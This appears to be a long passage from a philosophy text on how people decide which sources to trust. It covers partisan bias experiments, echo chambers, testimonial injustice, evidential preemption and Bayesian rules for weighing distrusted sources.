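In 2011 Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman asked 1,500 American adults to judge whether scientists were experts on climate change, nuclear waste or gun control. The scientists were equally qualified but took different positions. As van Doorn describes the result, participants were more likely to call a scientist an expert if the scientist supported the view that prevailed in their own cultural group. They seemed to judge expertise by the scientist's conclusion.

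This is what one would expect if people were protecting their groups, but expectation-based updating also predicts it. Suppose two people hear the same scientist say that human activity is warming the climate. One has a credence of 0.9 in this claim and the other 0.1, and both start with a mean trust of 0.67, as in Olsson's model. The first person's trust in the scientist rises to 0.74 and the second's falls to 0.55, although both care only about accuracy. Researchers call this the observational equivalence problem, because the two explanations predict the same behavior. The explanations still differ in whether they make the behavior reasonable. The second does so only if expectation-based updating is itself reasonable and the two people had good grounds for their initial credences.

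In *Rational Irrationality* (2016), John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky told people in Australia and the United States that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Australian supporters of free markets moved further toward the scientists' view than Australian opponents did, but the strongest American supporters of free markets became less inclined to accept it.

Cook and Lewandowsky reproduced this move away from the evidence with a Bayesian model in which a small number of American conservatives actively distrust climate scientists. Suppose someone thinks such strong agreement is twice as likely if scientists are suppressing dissent to protect a false theory as it is if the theory is true. Hearing about the agreement should lower that person's credence in the theory from 0.4 to 0.25. The model shows that the reaction can be consistent, even though it looks like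 a clear case of motivated reasoning. It doesn't show that the suspicion is justified, or that group loyalty did not produce it.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need a situation in which people who want the truth would behave differently from people who want to stay loyal. Creating a loyalty motive in the laboratory has not worked well. In a 2020 experiment, researchers reminded some Republicans of a threat to their group before they read messages about climate change, one of which said that most Republicans accept that it is happening. Millar objects that the reminder may simply have made participants think about what other Republicans believe, which they might then have used as evidence.

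Experiments have produced mixed results on whether party leaders' positions outweigh arguments. James Druckman and colleagues gave participants a strong argument on one side of a policy question and a weak one on the other. Without party labels, opinions moved toward the side with the strong argument. When participants learned that their own party's members of Congress backed the side with the weak argument, opinions moved toward that side. Van Doorn emphasizes a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues, in which policy messages persuaded Trump and Biden voters about as much when they knew their leader disagreed as when they did not. This is hard to explain if loyalty overrides argument. Druckman's result is less decisive because people who trust their party have some reason to treat its endorsement as evidence, though they seem to have given it too much weight.

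### Advisers on a task unrelated to politics

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, used a task on which political views could not be evidence of skill. Participants judged whether colored shapes were "blaps", supposedly a category they could learn from the shapes' features, but the researchers had assigned the labels at random. Between the shapes, participants answered political questions. For both the shapes and the political questions, they saw the answers of four advisers, which they believed were earlier participants but were actually computer programs. Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. In each pair, one adviser classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%.

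Participants saw each adviser judge 20 shapes, with feedback on every one, and then rated the advisers' competence. Next they judged new shapes, and each time could choose which of two advisers to hear from. The researchers had promised a bonus for good performance. They ran the experiment twice, with final samples of 97 and 101 people. They had excluded more than a third of those who started, because those people could not reliably say which advisers shared their politics. Participants with no preference would have chosen each adviser 25% of the time.

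| Adviser | Competence rating out of 100, first and second experiment | How often chosen, first and second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, right 80% of the time | 75 and 72 | 33% and 33% |
| Like-minded, right 50% of the time | 69 and 67 | 30% and 27% |
| Opposed, right 80% of the time | 63 and 62 | 24% and 23% |
| Opposed, right 50% of the time | 56 and 58 | 13% and 18% |

In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded adviser who was guessing above the accurate adviser who disagreed with them about politics. They also chose the guesser more often, though in the second experiment the difference could have been due to chance. The evidence they had seen strongly favored the accurate adviser. Someone who is right 80% of the time is 47 times as likely to get exactly 16 of 20 answers right as someone who is guessing.

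Van Doorn suggests that participants may have expected political opponents to take a trivial task less seriously, or to deceive them. Such expectations might justify some initial doubt, but not a low rating after seeing an opponent get 16 shapes right. Marks and colleagues attribute the result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect spreads to others. If so, participants sincerely but wrongly believed that like-minded advisers were better at the task. This would be a third explanation besides motivated reasoning and rational distrust, since people who want the truth can still misjudge a source.

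### Raising the stakes

Paying people for accuracy tests their motives more directly. Someone who discounts opponents because agreeing with them is unpleasant should do so less when it costs them money, whereas payment gives someone who sincerely thinks opponents are worse judges no reason to change. In *Sincere or motivated?*, Zhang and Rand (2023) recruited 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans to rate the accuracy of ten nonpolitical headlines, such as one in which a cardiologist warned against the keto diet. Participants then saw the rating of a Biden voter or a Trump voter and could revise their own. The adviser's rating always matched the average of professional fact-checkers, so following it was the right choice. Some participants could earn up to $10 for an accurate final rating, and others only one cent.

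Democrats moved less toward the rating when it came from a Trump voter, and the larger reward did not reduce the difference. Republicans showed no significant bias. When asked directly, Democrats were also more confident than Republicans that their own side was better at the task, and the larger reward did not change their answers. The two parties were almost equally accurate. The bias therefore seems to have come from a sincere but mistaken belief. Zhang and Rand had expected the opposite result.

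They acknowledge that $10 may be too little to overcome a strong motive, and that motivated reasoning may have shaped the mistaken belief in the first place. They also question what Marks and colleagues say about influence. Participants in that study had chosen which adviser to hear from, so the effect of the adviser's politics is hard to separate from the reasons for the choice.

### Learning which side's sources are accurate

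Zhang and Rand then told participants that in 17 of 20 comparisons between a Democrat and a Republican, one party's member had judged the headlines better. People who heard that their own side had done better became about 12 percentage points more confident in it. Those who heard that the other side had done better moved about 19 points toward that side. Participants changed their mistaken beliefs in response to evidence about performance, as one would hope under outcome-based updating.

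*Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments on how people learn which sources to trust over repeated rounds. In *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, which appears to be an earlier account of the work, Democrats and Republicans made estimates about neutral or political topics and revised them after hearing from a supporter of one of the parties. Feedback then showed them which sources were reliable. At first they gave more weight to sources from their own party, especially if they felt strongly hostile to the other one. With experience the bias shrank and sometimes reversed, as supporters of both parties came to rely on the accurate sources, whichever party those supported.

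Participants learned just as well when the topic was political, and paying them for accuracy did not help, which suggests that they already wanted to be right. They learned less well when it was harder to tell which sources were reliable. People who cared mainly about loyalty would be expected to keep favoring their own side even after seeing who was accurate. These results are the strongest evidence that people often use party as a first guess about reliability and give it up when they have better information.

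The conditions were unusually favorable, however, and *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments* reports a less encouraging result. In two experiments, 735 people judged political news headlines from a reliable source and an unreliable one, and saw fact-checkers' verdicts after each initial judgment. Political motives still distorted their views of which headlines were accurate and which source was reliable.

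One possible reason for the difference is that a fact-check is itself a report. Under expectation-based updating, someone who hears fact-checkers call a welcome headline false will trust the fact-checkers less. That person may therefore keep trusting the unreliable source even while trying to be accurate.

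## What a responsible listener owes to sources they distrust

People can learn from feedback which sources to trust, but only while they keep hearing from the sources they distrust. Researchers ensure this in experiments, but someone who distrusts a newspaper usually stops reading it and never finds out how often it was right. Some philosophers think it is irresponsible to shut sources out like this. O'Connor and Weatherall make nearly the opposite accusation, against people who accept evidence without asking where it came from.

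Most scientists do not trust data from a known quack. One reason to expect this caution is that scientists' mistakes affect other people. If a doctor relies on a quack's figures in a review article, colleagues who trust the doctor will repeat the error without knowing of the quack. Taking a report at face value amounts to vouching for its source, and a scientist should have some grounds for doing that.

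This charge is harder to apply when people disagree about who the quacks are. In the dispute over Lyme disease, mainstream physicians call their opponents quacks and give little weight to their clinical experience, or even to their published studies, which O'Connor and Weatherall call arguably more rigorous. A duty to consider the source requires only some judgment of the source's reliability, and a physician who based that judgment on laboratory methods or past results would fulfill the duty at least as well as one who based it on agreement with the source.

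### A party full of economists

In *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources*, Worsnip argues that people ought to read news from outlets whose politics differ from their own. This obligation mainly concerns what people read, rather than how much of it they believe or how they act on it, so someone can meet it while distrusting much of what those outlets report.

Some philosophers would deny that a person's choice of sources can be an intellectual fault. On what Worsnip calls the austere view, we can criticize beliefs as unreasonable but not the way someone gathers evidence. On this view, someone who reads only one newspaper does nothing unreasonable, provided they allow for its slant.

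Worsnip tests the austere view with an example adapted from the philosopher Roger White. At a party full of economics professors, everyone you ask says that interest rates will go up this year. You then discover that someone questioned the professors at the door and had everyone who gave a different answer shot. Once you know this, the guests' agreement is much weaker evidence that rates will go up, or no evidence at all.

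How much force selected testimony loses depends on what else you know. Suppose a host polls 100 professors and invites everyone who predicts that rates will rise, and no one else. The professors made up their minds independently, and each had a 60% chance of predicting a rise if rates will go up and a 40% chance if they won't. If you count 40 guests, you know that the other 60 professors didn't predict a rise. That split is about 3,300 times more likely if rates won't rise than if they will, so a room of 40 economists who all predict a rise is strong evidence that there won't be one. You can work this out only because you know how many professors there were at the start. Newspaper readers don't know how many stories the editors left out, so they can't correct for the omissions.

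If you had no way of finding out about the shootings, you would be blameless for believing the guests. Worsnip then considers someone who unknowingly filters their own evidence by always choosing outlets they find agreeable. This person also fails to discount the evidence because they don't know about the filter, so on the austere view they should be blameless too. Worsnip thinks they can still be criticized, most obviously for the filtering.

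A defender of the austere view could reply that this person does hold a careless belief, that their newspapers give them a fair sample. Even so, discounting would not replace wider reading. Perfect discounting only removes confidence the reader should not have had, and they still would not know what was in the missing stories. Worsnip adds that voting on the basis of carelessly gathered evidence is also morally reckless.

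Readers can't easily avoid the problem by choosing only unbiased outlets. If "unbiased" means accurate, people will judge accuracy by their own beliefs and end up with outlets that agree with them. If it means giving every side equal space, an unbiased newspaper would mislead its readers about climate change. Worsnip prefers to call reporting biased when the wrong kind of influence explains it, such as an owner's financial interests or an editor's wish to keep awkward facts quiet, but readers can seldom see such influences in a single outlet.

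Readers can see more of what newspapers leave out by comparing two from opposite sides. After the Brexit vote in 2016, left-leaning British newspapers reported the fall of the pound prominently, but when it later recovered much of its value, they mostly reported this in their business sections. Worsnip says that right-wing newspapers were also extremely selective about Brexit, and suggests subscribing to the daily emails of one newspaper from each side for two weeks to see what each omits. This applies even to people who are right about politics, since their own side's newspapers also have reasons to omit things.

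### Distrust as an injustice

Unwarranted distrust can also wrong the speaker. Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker who wrote *Against Gullibility*) calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. A central example in her *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The white jurors convict Robinson, a Black man, of rape despite clear evidence that he is telling the truth. Their prejudice wrongs Robinson terribly and also leaves them with a false belief.

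Worsnip uses this idea against Rini's defense of partisan trust, which relies on the fact that members of my party tend to be right in my own judgment. The racist juror also finds the speaker untrustworthy in his own judgment, and hardly anyone would call his distrust reasonable for that reason. Rini could answer that a person's party is evidence of their values, whereas their race is no evidence of their honesty. That reply is fair when the question is about values, but it doesn't justify the ratings of participants who placed a political opponent with 16 correct answers out of 20 below a like-minded adviser who was only guessing.

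Fricker is mainly concerned with prejudices, such as racism, that follow people through every part of their lives. But she also recognizes narrower cases, such as scientific journal referees who are dogmatically prejudiced against a research method and give too little credit to the people who use it. Jill may be treating Ian similarly. If she doubts his count of recovered patients because he believes in treatment B, and has no evidence that believers in B miscount, he can fairly complain, however well others treat him. He would have no such complaint if she had found errors in his earlier counts. On Fricker's account, a listener who misjudges a speaker because of misleading evidence, without prejudice, does not commit a testimonial injustice.

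### Not hearing outsiders and not believing them

Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two ways people can lose touch with outside sources. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. If all your friends are professors of aesthetics, you may hear about every new development in opera but not that your country is sliding into fascism, even though each friend is intelligent and reliable. In an echo chamber, members learn to distrust outsiders, so they may hear them every day without believing them. The beliefs members must share to belong include reasons for that distrust.

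People in bubbles also tend to become overconfident. Suppose I choose diet advisers because they believe in the Paleo diet. Their unanimous praise for it should count for little, even if each reached that opinion independently, because I would not have chosen anyone who disagreed.

Worsnip's remedy of reading a wider range of newspapers can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may do nothing or even make things worse. In 2016 Edgar Welch took an assault rifle into a pizza restaurant to investigate an online forum's conspiracy theory that powerful Democrats kept child slaves there. He found none and gave himself up. Forum members decided that he was a paid actor and took this as further proof of the conspiracy.

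The believers made a mistake about likelihood ratios that others could have pointed out to them. Welch would find no children if there was no conspiracy, and would also appear to find none if the conspirators had staged the event. The news was therefore about as probable under either explanation, so at most the believers could say that it left their opinion unchanged, and they had no grounds for becoming more confident.

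Nguyen also uses the distinction to answer studies that dismiss the whole problem because most people see news from across the political spectrum. Such findings are evidence against bubbles, but they do not show whether people believe what they see.

Members of an echo chamber may not be fully responsible for their beliefs. Some grew up in one, and someone who checks every claim with the people they trust may only become more convinced. Distrusting most people can also be right, as it would have been for an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise. Nguyen thinks that someone might have to rebuild their whole system of beliefs to escape, which may be more than we can reasonably expect of them.

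Levy (2021), in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, defends members of echo chambers more fully. Levy thinks we all live in echo chambers, because nobody can avoid trusting some people and distrusting others. Critics worry that members become more certain as they hear each other agree, while dismissing outsiders' disagreement because they expected it. Levy replies that these two processes are inconsistent, because if expected disagreement from outsiders carries no weight, then equally expected agreement from friends should carry none either.

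This is a good argument about consistent listeners, but people could still apply one standard to outsiders and another to friends. Levy considers the evidence that people depart from Bayesian reasoning in such cases weak. He still doesn't recommend ignoring dissenters, and thinks a listener can reasonably give dissent no weight only when extremely confident, as when someone denies that 2 + 2 = 4. He blames the misleading evidence that reaches people, and wants reliable voices to replace unreliable ones.

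### Warnings about what opponents will say

Speakers often create distrust of a source before their listeners hear from it. In 2015 the television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers that President Obama would blame falling wages on the recession he had inherited, and then gave his own explanation. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. He argues, in a paper of that name, that whenever it is rational to accept a speaker's claim, it is also rational to accept the speaker's warning about what others will say. When listeners later hear the opposing view, they have already taken it into account, so it does not change their minds.

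Suppose your credence that a medicine is safe is 0.5. A doctor says it is safe, and you take this statement to have a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises your credence to 0.8. If an equally reliable colleague independently said it was unsafe, your credence would return to 0.5. Now suppose the first doctor warns you that this colleague will say the medicine is unsafe. If you believe the warning, you have learned the colleague's opinion, and your credence should fall to 0.5 immediately. It can rightly stay there when the colleague speaks, because you have already counted their opinion. If you had stayed at 0.8 both after the warning and after the colleague spoke, you would never have counted it.

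A warning can justify staying at 0.8 if it shows that the speaker understands the opposing evidence and knows what is wrong with it. A pharmacist might say, "The leaflet will tell you not to take these together, but that applies to a much higher dose." The pharmacist knows what is in the leaflet and more, and most customers have reason to believe this.

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, argues that when a speaker warns you that others will disagree, any reason to discount those others comes from the speaker's known reliability. If a stranger tells you that it is 2 PM and adds that other people may say it is 4 PM, you should trust the stranger less than if they had just told you the time. If a random passerby gives you an opinion on a Supreme Court decision and predicts that others will disagree, you have no reason to ignore the next person who does. If a professor of constitutional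 law gave the same warning, you would have a reason to disregard what patrons of your local bar say about the decision, but not what an equally eminent professor says.

You should not trust someone more because an objection they predicted turns up. Anyone with a controversial opinion, whether a fraud or an honest expert, can foresee that others will dispute it. Begby (2022) argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that groups that hear such warnings can become polarized without any individual being irrational, though the result is often bad for the group. If so, the speakers who give the warnings bear some of the responsibility. Their listeners can still ask whether their only reason for distrusting a source came from one of its rivals.

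### Reasons for not listening

No one has time to listen to everybody, but Worsnip argues that the obligation to listen to sources we distrust does not require more reading, because an hour divided between two newspapers is better than an hour spent on one. Even one newspaper's front page is better than links that friends share on social media, because the newspaper, the friends and sometimes an algorithm have already filtered those links.

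Worsnip also makes an exception for sources that a reader is justified in thinking factually unreliable, but suspects that people apply it too readily. Worsnip, who doesn't share Fox News's politics, occasionally reads its website and rarely finds plainly false factual statements there, but often finds its opinions or choice of stories objectionable.

Listening to a bad source can also do harm. Levy cites the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's point that a habit of ignoring climate skeptics protects people from misleading evidence. Deciding beforehand not to believe a source only partly protects the listener, because repetition can make a statement seem more likely to be true. The psychologist Lynn Hasher and colleagues found this effect in 1977, and other researchers have repeatedly confirmed it.

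Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that people should sometimes refuse to be persuaded by an argument even if each step seems compelling and they cannot find a flaw. For example, someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy should not be swayed by a clever argument that he didn't. Fantl accepts, in some cases, the conclusion that seemed absurd in Kripke's paradox. Harman replied to the paradox that new evidence can destroy knowledge, but Fantl thinks people often still know something after hearing an argument against it that they cannot answer.

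Amateurs have the strongest case for giving little weight to a distrusted source's argument. Someone who knows nothing about ballistics may find a conspiracy theorist's argument flawless only because they can't recognize a flaw. If a bad argument would look as good to them as a sound one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and its looking good is almost no evidence that it is sound. But the same is true of the arguments for the accepted view, so the amateur's knowledge that Oswald acted alone has to rest on something else, such as well-founded trust in historians.

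The philosopher Heather Battaly understands closed-mindedness as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant alternatives. She argues that it can be a virtue in a hostile environment, where someone who already knows the truth is surrounded by misleading sources.

Both defenses apply only to people who do know, and Fantl admits that his principle gives them no way to tell whether they do. The principle is therefore risky as a general policy, although it explains why a historian need not reconsider whether the Holocaust happened each time someone denies it. Fantl also thinks that closed-minded listeners can be dishonest. If they pretend to be open to persuasion in the hope of changing the other person's mind, they are deceiving someone who might not have wanted the conversation on those terms.

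### Learning from outcomes

To answer both charges, a listener needs a rule that discounts unreliable sources without silencing people who disagree and are right. The table applies five such rules to the company that ran ten studies and published one, and to an honest dissenter who is right when most people are wrong.

| Rule | The company | The dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from outcomes | Loses trust if the product turns out not to work | Gains trust if the facts come out |
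| Distrust statistical outliers | Keeps trust if its one study looks ordinary | Loses trust if most others share a mistake |
| Rely on neutral reviewers | Loses trust if the reviewers can see all ten studies | Gains trust among people who accept the reviewers |
| Check the data directly | Keeps trust, because the published data are real | Gains trust among people able to judge the data |
| Never give a source zero weight | Keeps a little influence | Keeps a little influence |

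Outcome-based updating comes closest to answering both charges, but it takes many outcomes to tell a good source from a mediocre one. Suppose you think a source is equally likely to be one that is right 80% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. If it gets eight of its first ten checkable claims right, your probability that it is the 80% kind rises only to 0.71. If it gets 16 of 20 right, the probability rises to 0.86, but a source that makes one checkable claim a year would need two decades to reach 20 claims.

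Barrett, Skyrms and Mohseni (2017), in *Self-Assembling Networks*, simulated what a community can gain when everyone learns from outcomes. Their groups had five or twenty agents, each with its own fixed chance of solving a problem by observing nature. An agent drew a ball from an urn to decide whether to observe nature or ask another agent. The urn started with one ball for nature and one for each agent, and whenever the chosen source led to the truth, the agent added another ball for that source. In a group of five, the first success raised the chance of consulting that source again from one in six to two in seven.

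Over 200 problems, with 100 rounds on each, the agents came to rely on good sources. On average, they reached the truth 76% of the time in groups of five and 79% in groups of twenty, compared with 50% if they had worked alone. The worst observers gained the most. The bottom quarter reached 73% and 78%, compared with 12.5% alone. The best quarter did slightly worse than they would have done alone, at 86% and 82% instead of 87.5%. Barrett and colleagues attribute this loss to the agents having to discover who was best, which nobody knew beforehand. When messages sometimes went wrong, the overall averages fell to 64% and 65%.

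These agents assess their sources without ever comparing beliefs with them. But they need to know soon after each consultation whether it worked, and in the model they always do. In real life, a patient who recovers may never find out whether the doctor's advice helped. If agents instead counted a consultation as successful whenever the answer seemed right to them, they would be practicing expectation-based updating. When no outcome ever becomes known, as in Ann and Beth's dispute over abortion, agents have nothing to learn from.

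The agents would also be slow to notice that a source had become unreliable. A failed consultation neither adds nor removes a ball, so a source with a hundred past successes would keep most of its influence long after it began to mislead people. Sources don't get worse in the simulations, because each agent's skill stays the same. But a real company may report its sales accurately for years, because auditors check them, and still misreport its safety tests.

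### Comparing sources with one another

O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists could learn to be wary of sources whose evidence persistently differs, statistically, from that of most others. This rule does not depend on outcomes, and they think it might protect scientists from misleading sources without splitting the community. They admit that it is harder to apply than judging people by their beliefs, and they report no simulations of it.

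A single odd result is a weak reason to distrust a source. Suppose ten honest doctors each try a treatment that works 60% of the time on 100 patients. There is about a 41% chance that at least one of them will report a success rate ten or more points away from 60%. Listeners who distrusted every outlier would often distrust a doctor who was just lucky or unlucky. If all ten repeated the trial, the chance that any of them would be that far off both times is under 3%, so a second odd result is a much better reason for suspicion.

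Listeners who use this rule need several independent sources that have measured the same thing and published their figures. The rule doesn't use the listeners' own opinion of the treatment, which is a clear advantage over Holman and Bruner's test, in which agents compared a neighbor's data with their own current views. But a propagandist who circulates other people's genuine results, as the tobacco industry did, will not show up as an outlier.

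The rule fails badly when most sources share a mistake. The physicist Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge as slightly too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. According to Richard Feynman, later physicists approached the correct value only gradually, because they looked harder for errors when their figure was much higher than Millikan's than when it was close to his. The physicist with the most accurate measurement would have been the outlier. Scientists can reduce this danger by investigating why a source differs before they discount it.

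### Neutral reviewers and raw data

For the Lyme dispute, O'Connor and Weatherall propose that a neutral body, such as independent researchers convened through the National Science Foundation, should review the evidence. Physicians who distrust the other side might listen to people whose views are closer to their own.

By their own formula, this would work only until the reviewers reached a conclusion. If a skeptic has a credence of 0.2 that long-term antibiotics help, and m is 2, a reviewer at 0.5 could move the skeptic 40% as far as a fully trusted source would. If the evidence then raised the reviewer's credence to 0.95, the gap between their credences would grow to 0.75 and the skeptic would stop listening. The reviewers can keep their influence only if both sides trust them for how they work rather than for what they currently believe.

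In 2006 the Infectious Diseases Society of America published guidelines that advised against long courses of antibiotics for chronic Lyme disease. Connecticut's attorney general investigated the society, and in 2008 it agreed to let a new panel, screened for conflicts of interest by an outside ethicist, review the guidelines. In 2010 the panel upheld all the recommendations. This may have given undecided doctors a good reason to trust the guidelines, but many patients and Lyme-literate physicians still rejected them.

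Listeners might avoid the problem of trust by checking the data themselves, which is sometimes easy. The researchers Nick Brown and James Heathers devised a test for studies that report an average of whole-number answers. If 28 people answered, the average can round to 5.18 or 5.21, but not to 5.19. In 2017 they reported that about half of the 71 psychology articles they tested contained at least one impossible average. Anyone with a calculator can run this test, and the result doesn't depend on their opinion of the author.

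Most evidence is hard to check, because even specialists have to take much of their colleagues' work on trust. An outsider who sees the figures still has to trust that someone measured them properly, and careful fabrications may pass every test. Checking also reveals nothing about studies that a source has withheld. Checking is most useful when a source shares everything and specialists on both sides have time to look.

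### Keeping a distrusted source within hearing

The simplest safeguard is always to give a source some weight, which requires no information about the source. In the simulations of mistrust, this prevented permanent polarization, although agreement could take a very long time. Suppose Jill has a credence of 0.1 that treatment B is better, and she always moves her credence at least 5% of the way toward what a report would justify at face value. If Ian keeps reporting seven recoveries out of ten and she moves only that minimum, she will need 23 reports to get past 0.5, compared with two if she took them at face value.

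However, Jill would also get past 0.5 after 23 reports if Ian had made them all up. A fixed minimum weight raises her credence equally fast whether the source is lying or honestly disagrees with her. She would do better to keep a small credence that Ian is honest and work out how much weight each report deserves.

Suppose a listener thinks there is only a 5% chance that a source reports the results of the earlier test faithfully, and a 95% chance that it always says "positive". Ten positive reports in a row then leave a credence of 0.5 almost unchanged, so a persistent liar can hardly mislead the listener. But a single negative report keeps its full weight and lowers the credence to 0.2, and a listener who ignores the source will miss it.
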